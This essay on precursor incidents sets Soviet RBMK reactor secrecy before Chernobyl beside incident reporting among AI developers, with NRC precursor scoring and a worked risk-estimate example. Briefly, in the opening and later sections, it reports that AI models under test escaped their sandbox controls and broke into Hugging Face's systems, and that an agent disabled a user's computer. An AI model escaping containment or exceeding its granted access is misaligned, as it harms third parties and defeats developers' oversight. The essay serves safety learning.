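# Secrecy about precursor incidents: Soviet RBMK reactors and incident sharing among AI developers

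## What a precursor incident is and how organisations learn from one

On 26 April 1986, a power surge during a test destroyed the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type with a graphite core and water cooling. Several other stations ran RBMKs, and some had already had trouble that pointed to the faults behind the disaster. Leningrad had an accident in 1975, but eleven years later the operating staff at Chernobyl still did not know its nature or causes, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). In that report, usually known as INSAG-7, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised their 1986 account of the disaster.

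A warning existed but did not reach the people who needed it. Soviet secrecy, the familiar explanation, may well account for much of this failure, but it cannot account for all of it. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina station in Soviet Lithuania found a fault in the way RBMK reactors shut down. The chief designer told the other stations about the fault, but nobody corrected it.

The same question now arises about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed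 to act on several earlier warning signs.

### Precursor incidents and near misses

A precursor incident is an event that reveals a fault or a sequence of events that could cause a serious accident under slightly different conditions. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Suppose a driver brakes for a red light, but the pedal sinks to the floor and the car rolls across a junction that happens to be empty. This is a near miss, and it is also a precursor incident because the fault remains and could cause a crash later. If a mechanic instead finds the leaking brake line during a service, the discovery gives the same warning, though nobody has come close to harm. A precursor incident can also cause damage itself, as the Leningrad accident did.

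These definitions are close to one that William Corcoran, a nuclear safety specialist, contributed to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), an American study of how dangerous industries use such warnings. By his definition, a precursor would have led to a serious event "if a small set of behaviors or conditions had been slightly different". The study's committee treated a near miss as a particularly severe precursor, a sequence of events that needed only one more to become an accident.

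An organisation's threshold for reporting determines which incidents it learns about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserves the word "precursor" for events above a set level of severity. A high threshold like this keeps the number of events manageable but can exclude an important one that nobody anticipated, while a low threshold can produce so many false alarms that important reports are missed. The National Academy of Engineering committee thought that it may be impossible to define precisely what to report for a new technology.

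Definitions of an AI incident already differ on whether to include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts them. The definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) takes that definition as its starting point. The OECD classes events that could plausibly lead to harm as "hazards" instead. If a reporting rule adopted the OECD's definition of "incident" but didn't cover hazards, a developer would not have to report a model that escaped its test environment but caused no harm.

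Near misses let organisations learn about a danger without the harm of an accident. They happen far more often than accidents, the equipment is usually intact afterwards, and witnesses have less reason to keep silent. They are also ambiguous, because engineers can disagree about whether a near miss proves a weakness or proves that the defences work. After an accident, the earlier warning looks obvious, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias can distort judgements of the Soviet record. INSAG-7 allows for it by saying that the Leningrad event indicated the danger "in retrospect".

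### The five steps from warning to prevention

For a warning to prevent an accident, someone must notice it, record it, analyse it, pass it on and act on it. These five steps condense a longer list in an IAEA safety guide on "operating experience", the nuclear industry's term for what plants learn from events at their own site and elsewhere.

The people nearest the machine (operators, maintenance crews and test engineers) notice that something did not behave as expected, using whatever instruments or automatic monitors they have. Noticing fails when the instruments do not show the problem or when the people watching do not know what normal behaviour looks like.

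The same people usually have to record the incident, in a report or log that a stranger can read later. Staff who expect punishment do not write things down. Companies also have a reason to avoid written reports, which can become evidence in court that they knew of a fault. The National Academy of Engineering committee noted that some may rely on word of mouth instead. The IAEA guide recommends that anyone on site be able to file a report, anonymously if need be. It also recommends a "just culture", in which management does not punish honest mistakes but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations.

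Analysis needs people with time, technical knowledge and enough independence from the managers whose decisions they may have to criticise. They should establish what happened, why it happened and what could have happened. An organisation that stops after the first two will repair the broken part but miss the larger accident that could have followed. People can also stop treating an incident as a warning when it keeps happening without serious harm. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, cameras had recorded insulating foam striking shuttles on 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures existed. NASA engineers monitored and studied the strikes, but grew used to them as shuttles kept returning safely. NASA had the observations and records but misjudged what they meant, and foam then pierced Columbia's wing.

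Managers, designers, regulators and industry bodies have to pass the lesson on to everyone running similar equipment, in a form those people can use. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it and United alerted all its pilots, but there was no channel for telling TWA's. A year and a half before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio experienced a similar stuck valve and similar confusion in the control room. The plant learned from the incident but didn't inform anyone outside. Neither failure to share has to be explained by deliberate concealment, since each organisation had dealt with its own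 problem and had no routine for telling others.

The people who control the design, the budget and the operating rules are responsible for acting on a warning. They should change a part, procedure or training course, or write down why they are changing nothing. This step fails when the repair is expensive, production comes first, or they believe the dangerous conditions will never arise.

In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) surveyed Dutch safety professionals about how well their organisations learn from incidents, using a model with eleven steps in four stages. Of the 303 whose answers they analysed, 65% thought their organisation investigated incidents well in practice, 60% that it planned remedies well, 51% that it carried them out well, and 38% that it evaluated the results well. Because each stage depends on the one before, the researchers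 multiplied the four figures and concluded that organisations use less than 10% of what they could learn.

The multiplication probably exaggerates the loss. It gives the share of organisations that do all four things well only if skill at one stage is unrelated to skill at the next. But a single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in the survey's answers about practice, which suggests that the skills are related. If the good organisations are good at every stage, the true share could be as high as 38%. The figures also record professionals' opinions of their employers rather than tracking actual lessons from report to remedy. A more modest conclusion still holds, which is that a strong investigation department cannot make up for weakness at later stages. The three companies that Drupsteen and colleagues visited mostly applied their lessons where the incident had happened,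 and lost planned remedies among many other tasks. The model covers only learning within one organisation, so it does not include the step that failed between United and TWA.

### Three kinds of withholding

"Secrecy" can refer to several practices, which affect these steps differently. Here it means withholding the details of an incident from people who could use them to improve safety. States and companies both do this, for different reasons.

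Classification is a state's legal restriction on who may know something, justified by national security. It usually works through the "need to know" rule, which the IAEA defines as giving people access only to the information that their authorised functions require. The rule is reasonable enough for military plans but awkward for precursor incidents, because somebody must decide in advance who will need the information, and it may not be clear that an operator at a distant plant needs it until the same fault appears there. This problem remains in civil nuclear safety. The IAEA's guide on operating experience leaves out security-related events, mainly because some of that information may be subject to confidentiality rules.

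Commercial confidentiality is a company's decision to keep information internal, often backed by contracts and trade-secret law. Companies usually do this to protect proprietary knowledge and their image, and to avoid lawsuits. A company can generally release its own information whenever it chooses, whereas an engineer who discloses information classified by the state risks prosecution.

Reporter confidentiality, by contrast, hides who reported an incident, or where it happened, so that the content can be shared. Wei and Heim distinguish open, confidential and anonymous reporting by who has access to the reporter's identity. In confidential reporting, the body that receives the report knows the reporter's name and protects it, so it can ask follow-up questions. Anonymous reporting is safer for the reporter but makes follow-up much harder.

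A system that shields its sources cannot easily punish them, but the public may want to know who was responsible. Wei and Heim found that systems which pursue both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals need opposite designs. Few companies will volunteer a report to an agency that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest that each goal may need its own system.

### Reactors and AI models

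A nuclear reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms in a chain reaction. Engineers call the tendency of this reaction to grow or die away "reactivity", and power rises when it is above zero. Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, which contain a material that absorbs neutrons. Pushing the rods in normally lowers reactivity, and pulling them out raises it. A scram is an emergency shutdown in which the rods go into the core together. In the RBMKs of 1986, full insertion took 18 seconds, which is slow for an emergency.

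The water that cooled the reactor also absorbed some neutrons. When more of it boiled into steam, fewer neutrons were absorbed, and in some conditions the reaction sped up and made still more steam. The void coefficient measures this effect ("voids" are steam bubbles), and a positive value means that more steam increases reactivity. The danger depended partly on how many control rods remained in the core. Operators could not easily monitor this number, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time.

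An AI model acquires its abilities in a training run, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. Developers don't specify the resulting behaviour in advance, so they have to discover it through evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Many evaluations now test AI agents, which are models that are given a task and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and take many actions without step-by-step human direction. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with access to a user's computer that altered the system until the machine no longer worked. For risky tests, developers put the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

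To find out why an agent misbehaved, investigators need its activity logs and, if available, its chain of thought, which is the text in which the model reasons before it acts. Public incident databases usually lack this material because it is sensitive and contributions are voluntary. The main public document about a model is its system card, which the developer publishes when it releases the model to report its tests, failures and safeguards. Developers may never publish a system card for a model they keep internal, such as the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

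### Why compare the two

Nuclear operators and AI developers both have to learn mainly from events smaller than the ones they fear. In both fields, several organisations run closely related systems, so a fault found at one quite likely exists at the others. RBMK stations shared a design, and AI developers share many training methods and test their agents in similar ways. In each field, the people who know most about a failure have reasons to keep it to themselves.

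The comparison between Chernobyl and AI is uneven because investigators could work back from the Chernobyl disaster to the warnings, while no failure of an AI system has yet caused a disaster of that size. Calling an AI incident a precursor is therefore a forecast, and more evidence about the Soviet Union would not change that.

Another difference is that Soviet nuclear power was a state monopoly, so the state could in principle have ordered a change at every RBMK at once. Frontier AI developers are mostly competing private firms. None of them can give orders to the rest, and a frank report may help a rival. But the Soviet monopoly did not guarantee that information was shared. INSAG-7 attributes the Chernobyl staff's ignorance of the Leningrad accident to poor communication between the different operating organisations.

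The other obvious difference is that AI developers replace their models every few months, while the RBMK design stayed much the same for years. What engineers learned at Leningrad in 1975 still applied in 1986, but a finding about one AI model may be out of date before the analysis is complete. Some findings stay relevant for longer, because a weakness in a sandbox can outlast several models and a fault that did little harm in one model may do more in a stronger successor. The IAEA guide advises nuclear plants not to dismiss a report from elsewhere merely because the design or equipment is different. An AI developer could nearly always give that reason for dismissing a rival's report.

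## Three warnings from RBMK reactors and how far each one travelled

The RBMK stations all ran versions of one design, so none could dismiss another's problems by saying its own reactors were different. Three events gave warning before the Chernobyl disaster: an accident at Leningrad in 1975, a fuel failure at Chernobyl Unit 1 in 1982, and the start-up tests at Ignalina in 1983. By the end of 1983, engineers had measured both of the faults that the IAEA's INSAG-7 treats as central to the disaster.

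### The two faults

Reactivity measures how the number of neutrons changes from one generation to the next. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, reactivity is (k − 1)/k. Physicists compare it with β (beta), the fraction of neutrons that appear late. Most neutrons are released the instant an atom splits, but a few come from the decay of the fragments, seconds or even a minute later. While reactivity is below β, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so power rises slowly enough for people and machines to respond. Above β, the reaction grows on the immediate neutrons alone, and power can multiply many times within a second.

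In an RBMK with fresh fuel, losing all the cooling water would have changed reactivity by −2β and stopped the reaction. In steady refuelling, when a station replaces spent fuel a little at a time, the same loss would have changed it by +4 to +5β, according to INSAG-7. Anything above +1β is enough for a runaway. The void coefficient in steady refuelling was 2.0 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for each per cent of steam, which gives a reactivity of 2 to 2.5% at 100% steam, so β in these reactors was about 0.5%.

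The effect grew as the fuel aged. A new core contained about 240 extra absorbers, which the operators removed as the fuel burned up, and the designers wanted to burn the fuel for as long as possible because this was cheaper. They had early evidence of the effect from Leningrad Unit 1, where measurements began in 1973 and the void coefficient rose from −0.22β with 211 extra absorbers to +5.1β with 32. The design papers nevertheless gave a negative value for both new and ageing cores. The designers had calculated that if a main pipe broke, reactivity would rise to +2β and then fall below zero, shutting the reactor down. Calculations made in 1980 and 1985 showed that it would rise to +5β without the later fall.

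The other fault was in the control rods. Each rod hung in a channel of water, with a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When an operator raised the absorber, the graphite took its place and kept out water, which would have absorbed neutrons. The core was seven metres high, and a fully raised rod left its graphite in the middle, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. In a scram the rod moved down, and the graphite pushed the lower column of water out of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity at the bottom rose, which is known as the positive scram effect. The rods took 18 seconds to go in, moving at 0.4 metres a second, because they fitted closely in their channels and had to force their way through the water.

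A scram was more dangerous when the operators had left fewer rods partly inserted. Engineers measured this "operating reactivity margin" in equivalent rods, and the permitted minimum was 15. The 1991 report of a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, reprinted in INSAG-7, gives figures from research done after the disaster. With a margin of about 30 rods, a scram cut reactivity strongly. With 15, it reduced reactivity by less than 1β in the first six seconds. With 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

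Each fault made the other worse. When the rods raised the power at the bottom of the core, more water boiled there, and the steam raised reactivity again. The core was so large that its top and bottom halves could behave almost like separate reactors, so power could rise uncontrollably in the bottom half while absorbers were still entering the top.

### Leningrad, 1975

The findings of the official investigation into the Leningrad accident remain unpublished. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) relies mostly on memoirs for the events of the night, above all those of Vitaly Abakumov, an engineer on the shift.

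During the night of 29–30 November 1975, the crew of Unit 1 was taking one of its two turbines out of service for repair. The reactor was at half power when an engineer disconnected the wrong generator, and the protection system shut the reactor down. Xenon, a product of fission that absorbs neutrons, then built up in the core. The crew could wait a day or two for the xenon to decay, or withdraw control rods to overcome it. They withdrew nearly all the rods, which took the reactivity margin below the limit in the operating rules. Abakumov blames pressure to meet the electricity plan and the crew's fear of losing their bonus.

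The chain reaction resumed in only one part of the core, around fuel channel 13-33, while xenon suppressed it elsewhere. As the operator, Mikhail Karrask, raised the power, that part overheated, the fuel's metal cladding failed and the channel burst. An alarm showed moisture in the graphite, and Karrask scrammed the reactor. The station later had to unload nearly a hundred leaking fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, and nobody told the people who lived nearby.

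A decade later, the crew at Chernobyl also had a reactor full of xenon at low power with almost all its rods out. Two men who were in the room at Leningrad disagree about whether the incident there came close to a disaster of that size. Karrask wrote that the shift had saved the country from one. Abakumov thinks such a disaster was impossible in the first unit because the rod effect there could not have produced enough steam. On either view, Leningrad was a precursor incident because it showed that an RBMK with almost all its rods out could run out of control in one small region.

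The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was also responsible for nuclear weapons, ran the Leningrad station and investigated the accident itself. Its commission officially attributed the accident to a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel. One anonymous witness claims that the staff hid important details from the investigators. If this is true, the record was already faulty when the investigators analysed it.

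The ministry's experts understood more than the official cause reflected. A May 1976 resolution, quoted by Shteynberg's commission, lists the growth of reactivity with steam among the unsolved problems and calls for a shutdown system fast enough to overcome it. The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, the scientific manager of the RBMK, wanted an additional, faster system. In a 1995 article for the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* (NEI), Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer in 1986, wrote that the investigators had recommended lowering the void coefficient, redesigning the rods and installing fast-acting emergency protection.

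The Soviet authorities made those repairs after 1986, so the 1976 analysis was good enough to act on. They fitted each core with up to 90 fixed absorbers, increased the fuel's enrichment, replaced the control rods and installed 24 fast-acting rods, which were meant to remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds.

The warning from Leningrad stayed inside the ministry that ran the plant. Chernobyl and Kursk belonged to the Power Ministry, whose staff could neither join the investigation nor read its papers. Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl engineer, was training at Leningrad at the time. Yusov and colleagues recount that when he went to the control room the next day, he could not read the shift log, because the station's director had forbidden sharing it with Power Ministry employees. That same day, 1 December 1975, the Soviet government approved the technical design of Chernobyl Units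 3 and 4.

From 1976 the stations moved to slightly more enriched fuel and gained automatic control of local power, and the later reactors had 211 control rods instead of 179. The new fuel helped only for a while, because the void coefficient climbed back towards +5β as the fuel burned. According to one researcher cited by Yusov and colleagues, the 15-rod minimum also dates from this time. If so, the operators at Chernobyl were given the rule without the reason for it. INSAG found that they thought the minimum was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core, and did not know that falling below it made the void coefficient more positive.

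### Chernobyl Unit 1, 1982

INSAG-7 says that the 1982 fuel failure at Chernobyl Unit 1, like the Leningrad accident, had already revealed major weaknesses in RBMKs and led to very limited changes at most. Its conclusions do not describe how the failure unfolded or say who investigated it. Chernobyl NPP's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, lists the failure among the accidents whose causes stayed hidden.

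This record is too thin to support much of an argument. It adds only that the fuel failed at Chernobyl itself, so the staff there did not depend on another ministry to learn of the failure, although they may well have depended on the designers to learn why it happened. The rule that kept Borets from the Leningrad log cannot explain this case.

### Ignalina, 1983

A test rather than an accident revealed the positive scram effect. In November and December 1983, start-up commissions for new reactors measured the rods' effect on reactivity at Ignalina Unit 1 and Chernobyl Unit 4. Unit 4 thus showed the fault about two and a half years before it exploded in 1986.

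The Kurchatov Institute quickly analysed the effect and warned that it was extremely dangerous. It described a case in which a reactor drops to half power, perhaps because one turbine has gone off line. Xenon builds up, the margin shrinks and the power becomes uneven from top to bottom. A scram at that point might add reactivity. The institute added, "It seems likely that a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations." It proposed that the designers change the rods to remove the water column, use the rods' measured properties to study how the RBMK would behave in accidents, and limit the number of fully withdrawn rods in the meantime. Shteynberg's commission believed that these measures might have prevented the disaster.

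Unlike the warning from Leningrad, this one reached other organisations. The chief engineering organisation told them, and every nuclear station with an RBMK, that it intended to restrict the complete withdrawal of rods from the core. It never imposed the restrictions, "and apparently the matter was forgotten" (INSAG-7). The chief design engineer had also promised design changes but did not make them, and the stations did not add his recommended precautions to their operating instructions. Many of those involved seem to have believed that the conditions for a dangerous positive scram would never occur.

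The chief designer recommended that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core, but a station that wrote this into its rules would still not have been safe. Shteynberg's commission pointed out that a crew could have followed the recommendation with a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, far below the existing minimum of 15. The proper fix was a new rod, and according to Dyatlov a new design was ready in December 1984.

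The designers may have known of the effect before anyone measured it. One of their proposals for offsetting it, dated 22 February 1977, was to push short absorber rods up into the bottom of the core during a scram. Most stations, including Chernobyl Unit 4, never adopted this proposal.

How far the news spread within each station is less certain. Chernobyl NPP states that the managers of all RBMK stations knew the results of the 1983 discussions, but that the reactor's creators neither informed the operating staff nor told them how to prevent the effect. If both statements are right, the warning reached the managers but not the control room operators. INSAG concluded only that nobody followed up whatever information had gone out.

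| Step | Leningrad Unit 1, 1975 | Chernobyl Unit 1, 1982 | Ignalina Unit 1 and Chernobyl Unit 4, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A restart with nearly all rods out burst a fuel channel | Fuel failed | Start-up tests showed that a scram could add reactivity |
| Noticed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded | Yes, though one witness claims that staff hid details | Unclear | Yes |
| Analysed | Yes, by the ministry that owned the station; the official cause was a manufacturing defect | Unclear | Yes, by the Kurchatov Institute and the chief designer, but without the fuller study of accidents that the institute wanted |
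| Passed on | Not to the Power Ministry's stations | Unclear | To the other organisations and all RBMK stations, but apparently not to control room staff |
| Acted upon | In part: richer fuel and local automatic control, but no fast shutdown system | Very limited changes at most | No: the designers announced limits on withdrawing rods and never imposed them |

### The account given in Vienna

From 25 to 29 August 1986, Soviet scientists explained the disaster to more than 500 experts from 62 countries at a meeting in Vienna. Their working document, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986), attributes the disaster to "a combination of several unlikely events". The delegation disclosed one of the two faults by listing a possible positive void coefficient among the RBMK's shortcomings.

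The document did not disclose that a scram could increase reactivity. It states that the rods' slow movement "is offset by their large number", and that a scram removes reactivity at 1β per second, which is enough to counter any positive effect. The passage gives that rate for a reactor with a margin of 30 rods. The reactor at Chernobyl had far fewer, and nothing in the passage would have led a foreign engineer to suspect the danger of a scram at such a low margin.

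INSAG wrote its first report within a week of the meeting. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1, praises the Soviet presentation as "frank and open" and treats the operators' errors and violations as the major factors in the disaster. It refers to a "series of wilful violations of procedure". The group also criticised the reactor, including its shutdown system, and warned that a report written so fast was unlikely to be right in every detail. But it did not try to work out a different sequence of events.

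The Soviet experts also told the meeting that nothing in 100 reactor-years of running RBMKs counted as a "precursor" of the accident. INSAG suspected that they were using the word more narrowly than others did, and asked for a new review of the operating record. The events it singled out for study were at Kursk, and it did not mention the 1975 incident at Leningrad or the 1983 tests when discussing this point.

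Officials in Moscow knew about the problem with the rods that the delegation did not mention. By its own account, the Soviet document was based on the conclusions of the government commission on the disaster. According to Chernobyl NPP, that commission had already recognised in May 1986 that the rods added reactivity as they began to enter the core. It had blamed two ministries, the state nuclear inspectorate and the station's managers, but the public heard only about the managers. Shteynberg's commission found that reports on several of the design defects had reached the government by early June but were missing from the papers for Vienna.

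Soviet engineers had meanwhile started fixing the fault. Within six weeks of the disaster they announced that all rods except the short ones would stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core, which is almost exactly the length of the lower water column. In Vienna, the delegation told the foreign experts about a new minimum insertion depth but not what it was for.

The fault became known because the delegation had supplied much accurate data. When analysts elsewhere fed the power levels and rod positions into their own models, some could not reproduce the surge that the Soviet scientists had described, because the void effect alone was too small. They looked for another source of reactivity, and the first public suggestion of a positive scram apparently came from the West. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987. Outsiders could calculate that something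 was missing from the partial disclosure, which they could not have done for Leningrad, where they had no data.

INSAG-7 followed in 1992, drawing largely on the work of two Soviet committees. Shteynberg led one of them. The other was under A. A. Abagyan, who had helped to prepare the Soviet document of 1986 and had then advised INSAG on its first report. INSAG now wrote that its earlier account "would have been different" if the Soviet side had revealed the features of the rods. It withdrew several charges against the operators:

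- No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, although Soviet experts had told INSAG that one did.
- No document had forbidden running all eight main pumps at once, though the flow through some of them exceeded the permitted rate.
- The chief engineer had the authority to approve switching off the emergency cooling system, and had done so.
- Normal procedures required the crew to block the automatic scram on loss of both turbines. INSAG-1 had stated that this scram would have saved the reactor. INSAG now thought it might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier.

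INSAG remained unsure what had started the surge. It thought the falling water flow had probably produced some extra steam and the scram had then probably been decisive. It added that the exact trigger mattered little, because a fault that could have caused the disaster had been known for years and left in place, which it called "reprehensible".

### What remained of the case against the operators

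INSAG still concluded that critical actions of the operators were "most ill judged". The test plan called for at least 700 megawatts. When the operators could not get the reactor back to that level, they changed the plan on the spot and went ahead at 200, when they should have stopped to think. They had also let the margin fall below 15 rods, for several hours on 25 April and again by one o'clock the next morning. With almost all the rods withdrawn to the top, even well-designed ones would have taken too long to work, and INSAG held that avoiding such a state should be "second nature" to any responsible crew. It also objected that the reactor had run at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling off. This had no effect on the accident, but it showed how lightly the station treated its safety systems.

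Dyatlov had written the test programme and was in the control room that night. He received a severe dose of radiation and spent almost four years in prison. His reply in NEI is angry, and he was not a neutral witness, but much of it is technical and can be checked.

Dyatlov denies that the scram merely worsened a surge already under way. He writes that the crew calmly pressed the button to shut the reactor down because the work was finished, and that the alarms for excessive power came three seconds later. According to the station's own history, too, no warning signal came before the button was pressed. Dyatlov also dismisses the importance of the 700 megawatts, a figure he had chosen himself because he expected to test some steam valves first, which required that much power. He thinks the reactor could have exploded at 700 megawatts too, and that it had no safe power level.

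He concedes that the crew let the margin fall to eight rods without noticing, since no instrument in front of them displayed it, and so have seven rods "on their conscience". But he concludes that the operators had made the bomb the designers built only very slightly bigger. By his calculation, a change of 25 rods alters the void effect by 0.5%, so the seven rods added 0.14% to an effect that already stood at 2.5 to 3%.

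The arithmetic is right, but a low margin also changed what the rods did in a scram. According to the figures in Shteynberg's report, a scram from the permitted margin of 15 rods still reduced reactivity, though weakly, whereas a scram from a margin of 7 increased it for eight seconds. Breaking the limit therefore mattered a great deal, but nobody had told the people who broke it why. Dyatlov's claim that even the designers did not know how strongly the margin affected the void coefficient is also doubtful. In 1980 their own institute had noted that a smaller margin made nearly all the coefficients more positive, in a study later used for the safety analysis of Chernobyl's planned third stage.

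INSAG's complaint about improvising the test still holds, because a crew doesn't need to know about hidden faults to stop when a plan has gone wrong. Its complaint about the rods is harder to defend. An experienced operator should have known that fully raised rods act late, but could not have been expected to guess that lowering them would at first increase reactivity.

Dyatlov also writes that operators had on earlier occasions seen alarms for high and fast-rising power just after a scram, when power should have been falling. The detectors connected to the automatic recorder reacted too slowly to capture such a surge, and the faster detectors had no recorder. Nobody could explain the alarms, so the crews put them down to faulty signals. If Dyatlov is right that the surges were real, operators had already seen the effect found at Ignalina in their own reactors, but did not recognise it because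 they did not know that a scram could raise power.

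## How hidden incidents distort estimates of risk

An operator who hears of a fault at another plant can check for it in their own. Such reports also help regulators and operators estimate how often the fault occurs, which they need to know when deciding whether a repair can wait. If someone hides a precursor incident, that estimate will be too low.

### Why analysts count precursors

The risk of a reactor accident can't be worked out from accident counts alone, because there have been too few accidents. Since 1969, American commercial plants have had one accident that damaged a reactor core, at Three Mile Island. The usual 90% confidence interval for a count of one runs from 0.05 to 4.7, so the true risk over that period could have been anywhere from a twentieth of the rate estimated from that count to almost five times that rate.

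Precursor counts give a firmer estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists 74 precursors for the ten years to 2024 in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), and the same method gives a range of 60 to 90. The US had 95 operating reactors in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, so each reactor has very roughly one precursor every 13 years.

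Counting only accidents also makes lucky managers look more skilled than they are. *The fair reward problem* (2019), a paper on mistaking luck for skill, argues that organisations grow overconfident if nobody penalises severe precursors that only luck kept from becoming accidents. Penalties also discourage reporting, so whoever judges the managers needs a record that the managers do not control.

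### How the NRC scores a precursor

In 1978 a review committee advised the NRC to analyse precursors systematically. The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer. The programme's first major report, which the National Academy of Engineering dates to June 1982, reviewed events from 1969 to 1979.

Analysts look for precursors in the event reports that American operators must file by law. A government laboratory first screens the reports for signs of trouble, such as a lost power supply or a failed safety system, and leaves out those about security. In 2024 there were 165 reports. Screening removed 141, and analysts classed nine of the remaining 24 as precursors. A tenth precursor, a failed emergency generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, was identified through an inspection because the operator had filed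 no report.

Analysts then calculate how close the plant came to an accident. If something upset the reactor, such as a sudden shutdown or a power cut, they work out the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. They use a computer model of the plant that maps the sequences of failures leading to core damage. They set the probability of whatever happened to 1, leave most other equipment at its normal failure rate, and add up the probabilities of all the sequences.

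If a safety system was broken but nothing disrupted the reactor's operation, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A backup generator that is out of order for nine months therefore scores far higher than one that is out for a day.

The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million. It calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000, and it reports significant precursors to Congress. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists more than 50 significant precursors, the latest in 2002. The highest score was 0.4, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama that an engineer started while using a candle to check for air leaks.

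The stuck valve at Davis-Besse scored only one in 1,000, although it could have served as a warning to operators at Three Mile Island. The score estimates how close one plant came to an accident on one day, so it leaves out how much other plants could learn from the event.

On 10 August 2020, a windstorm with gusts of perhaps 130 miles an hour hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its outside power lines. The reactor shut down, but its fuel still needed cooling, which two diesel generators powered. Debris then clogged a strainer in the water system that cooled one of the generators, and operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned after about 25 hours. Inspectors found no violations that were more than minor.

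The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) set the probability of losing outside power to 1 and treated the strainer as clogged. The standard model of the plant had no option for bypassing a strainer, so analysts added one. In the most likely sequence, both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems failed, and nobody restored power within half an hour. This sequence had a probability of 2.3 in 10,000, about 35% of the total. The full score was 8 in 10,000, with a 90% range from 1 to 20 in 10,000. Without the portable pumps and generators that the NRC had ordered plants to keep since 2012, the score would have been about ten times higher.

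A year after the storm, the NRC (2021) sent every American nuclear operator a notice about it. Its staff had modelled a similar storm at eight other plants and found that the danger varied greatly with site and design. The notice listed features that reduced the danger, including a way to bypass clogged strainers, and generators that do not depend on the same cooling water. It imposed no new requirements, but any operator could check its own plant against the list.

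### What a hidden precursor costs

The numbers in this example are invented. A fleet of similar reactors has precursors at an unknown rate, λ (lambda), measured in events per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). If the events are independent and the rate is steady, the number of precursors in any period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events.

Analysts can express their uncertainty about λ as a gamma distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible rate is. Its two parameters are equivalent to a record of *a* events in *b* reactor-years, with a best estimate of *a*/*b*. After *n* new events in *T* more reactor-years, analysts add *n* to *a* and *T* to *b*. This works because the curve is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) and the Poisson probability of *n* events in *T* years is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λT), so multiplying them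 gives another gamma curve with the updated parameters.

Suppose all operators start with the estimate they would have if they had seen 1 event in 100 reactor-years. The fleet then runs for another 100 reactor-years and has 3 precursors. One plant accounts for 10 of those reactor-years and has no precursors. Its operators' estimate depends on what the operators of the other plants tell them.

| What the plant knows | Calculation | Estimated rate per year | Probability it gives to a rate of 0.02 or more |
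|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting belief | 1/100 | 0.010 | 14% |
| All 3 precursors in the fleet's 100 years | (1+3)/(100+100) | 0.020 | 43% |
| Only its own 10 quiet years | 1/(100+10) | 0.009 | 11% |
| A false report that the fleet had no precursors in 100 years | 1/(100+100) | 0.005 | 2% |

Hiding one of the three precursors would lower the shared estimate from 0.020 to 0.015 precursors per reactor-year, and hiding all three would lower it to 0.005. If each precursor had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, hiding all three would lower the estimated accident rate from one in 50,000 reactor-years to one in 200,000.

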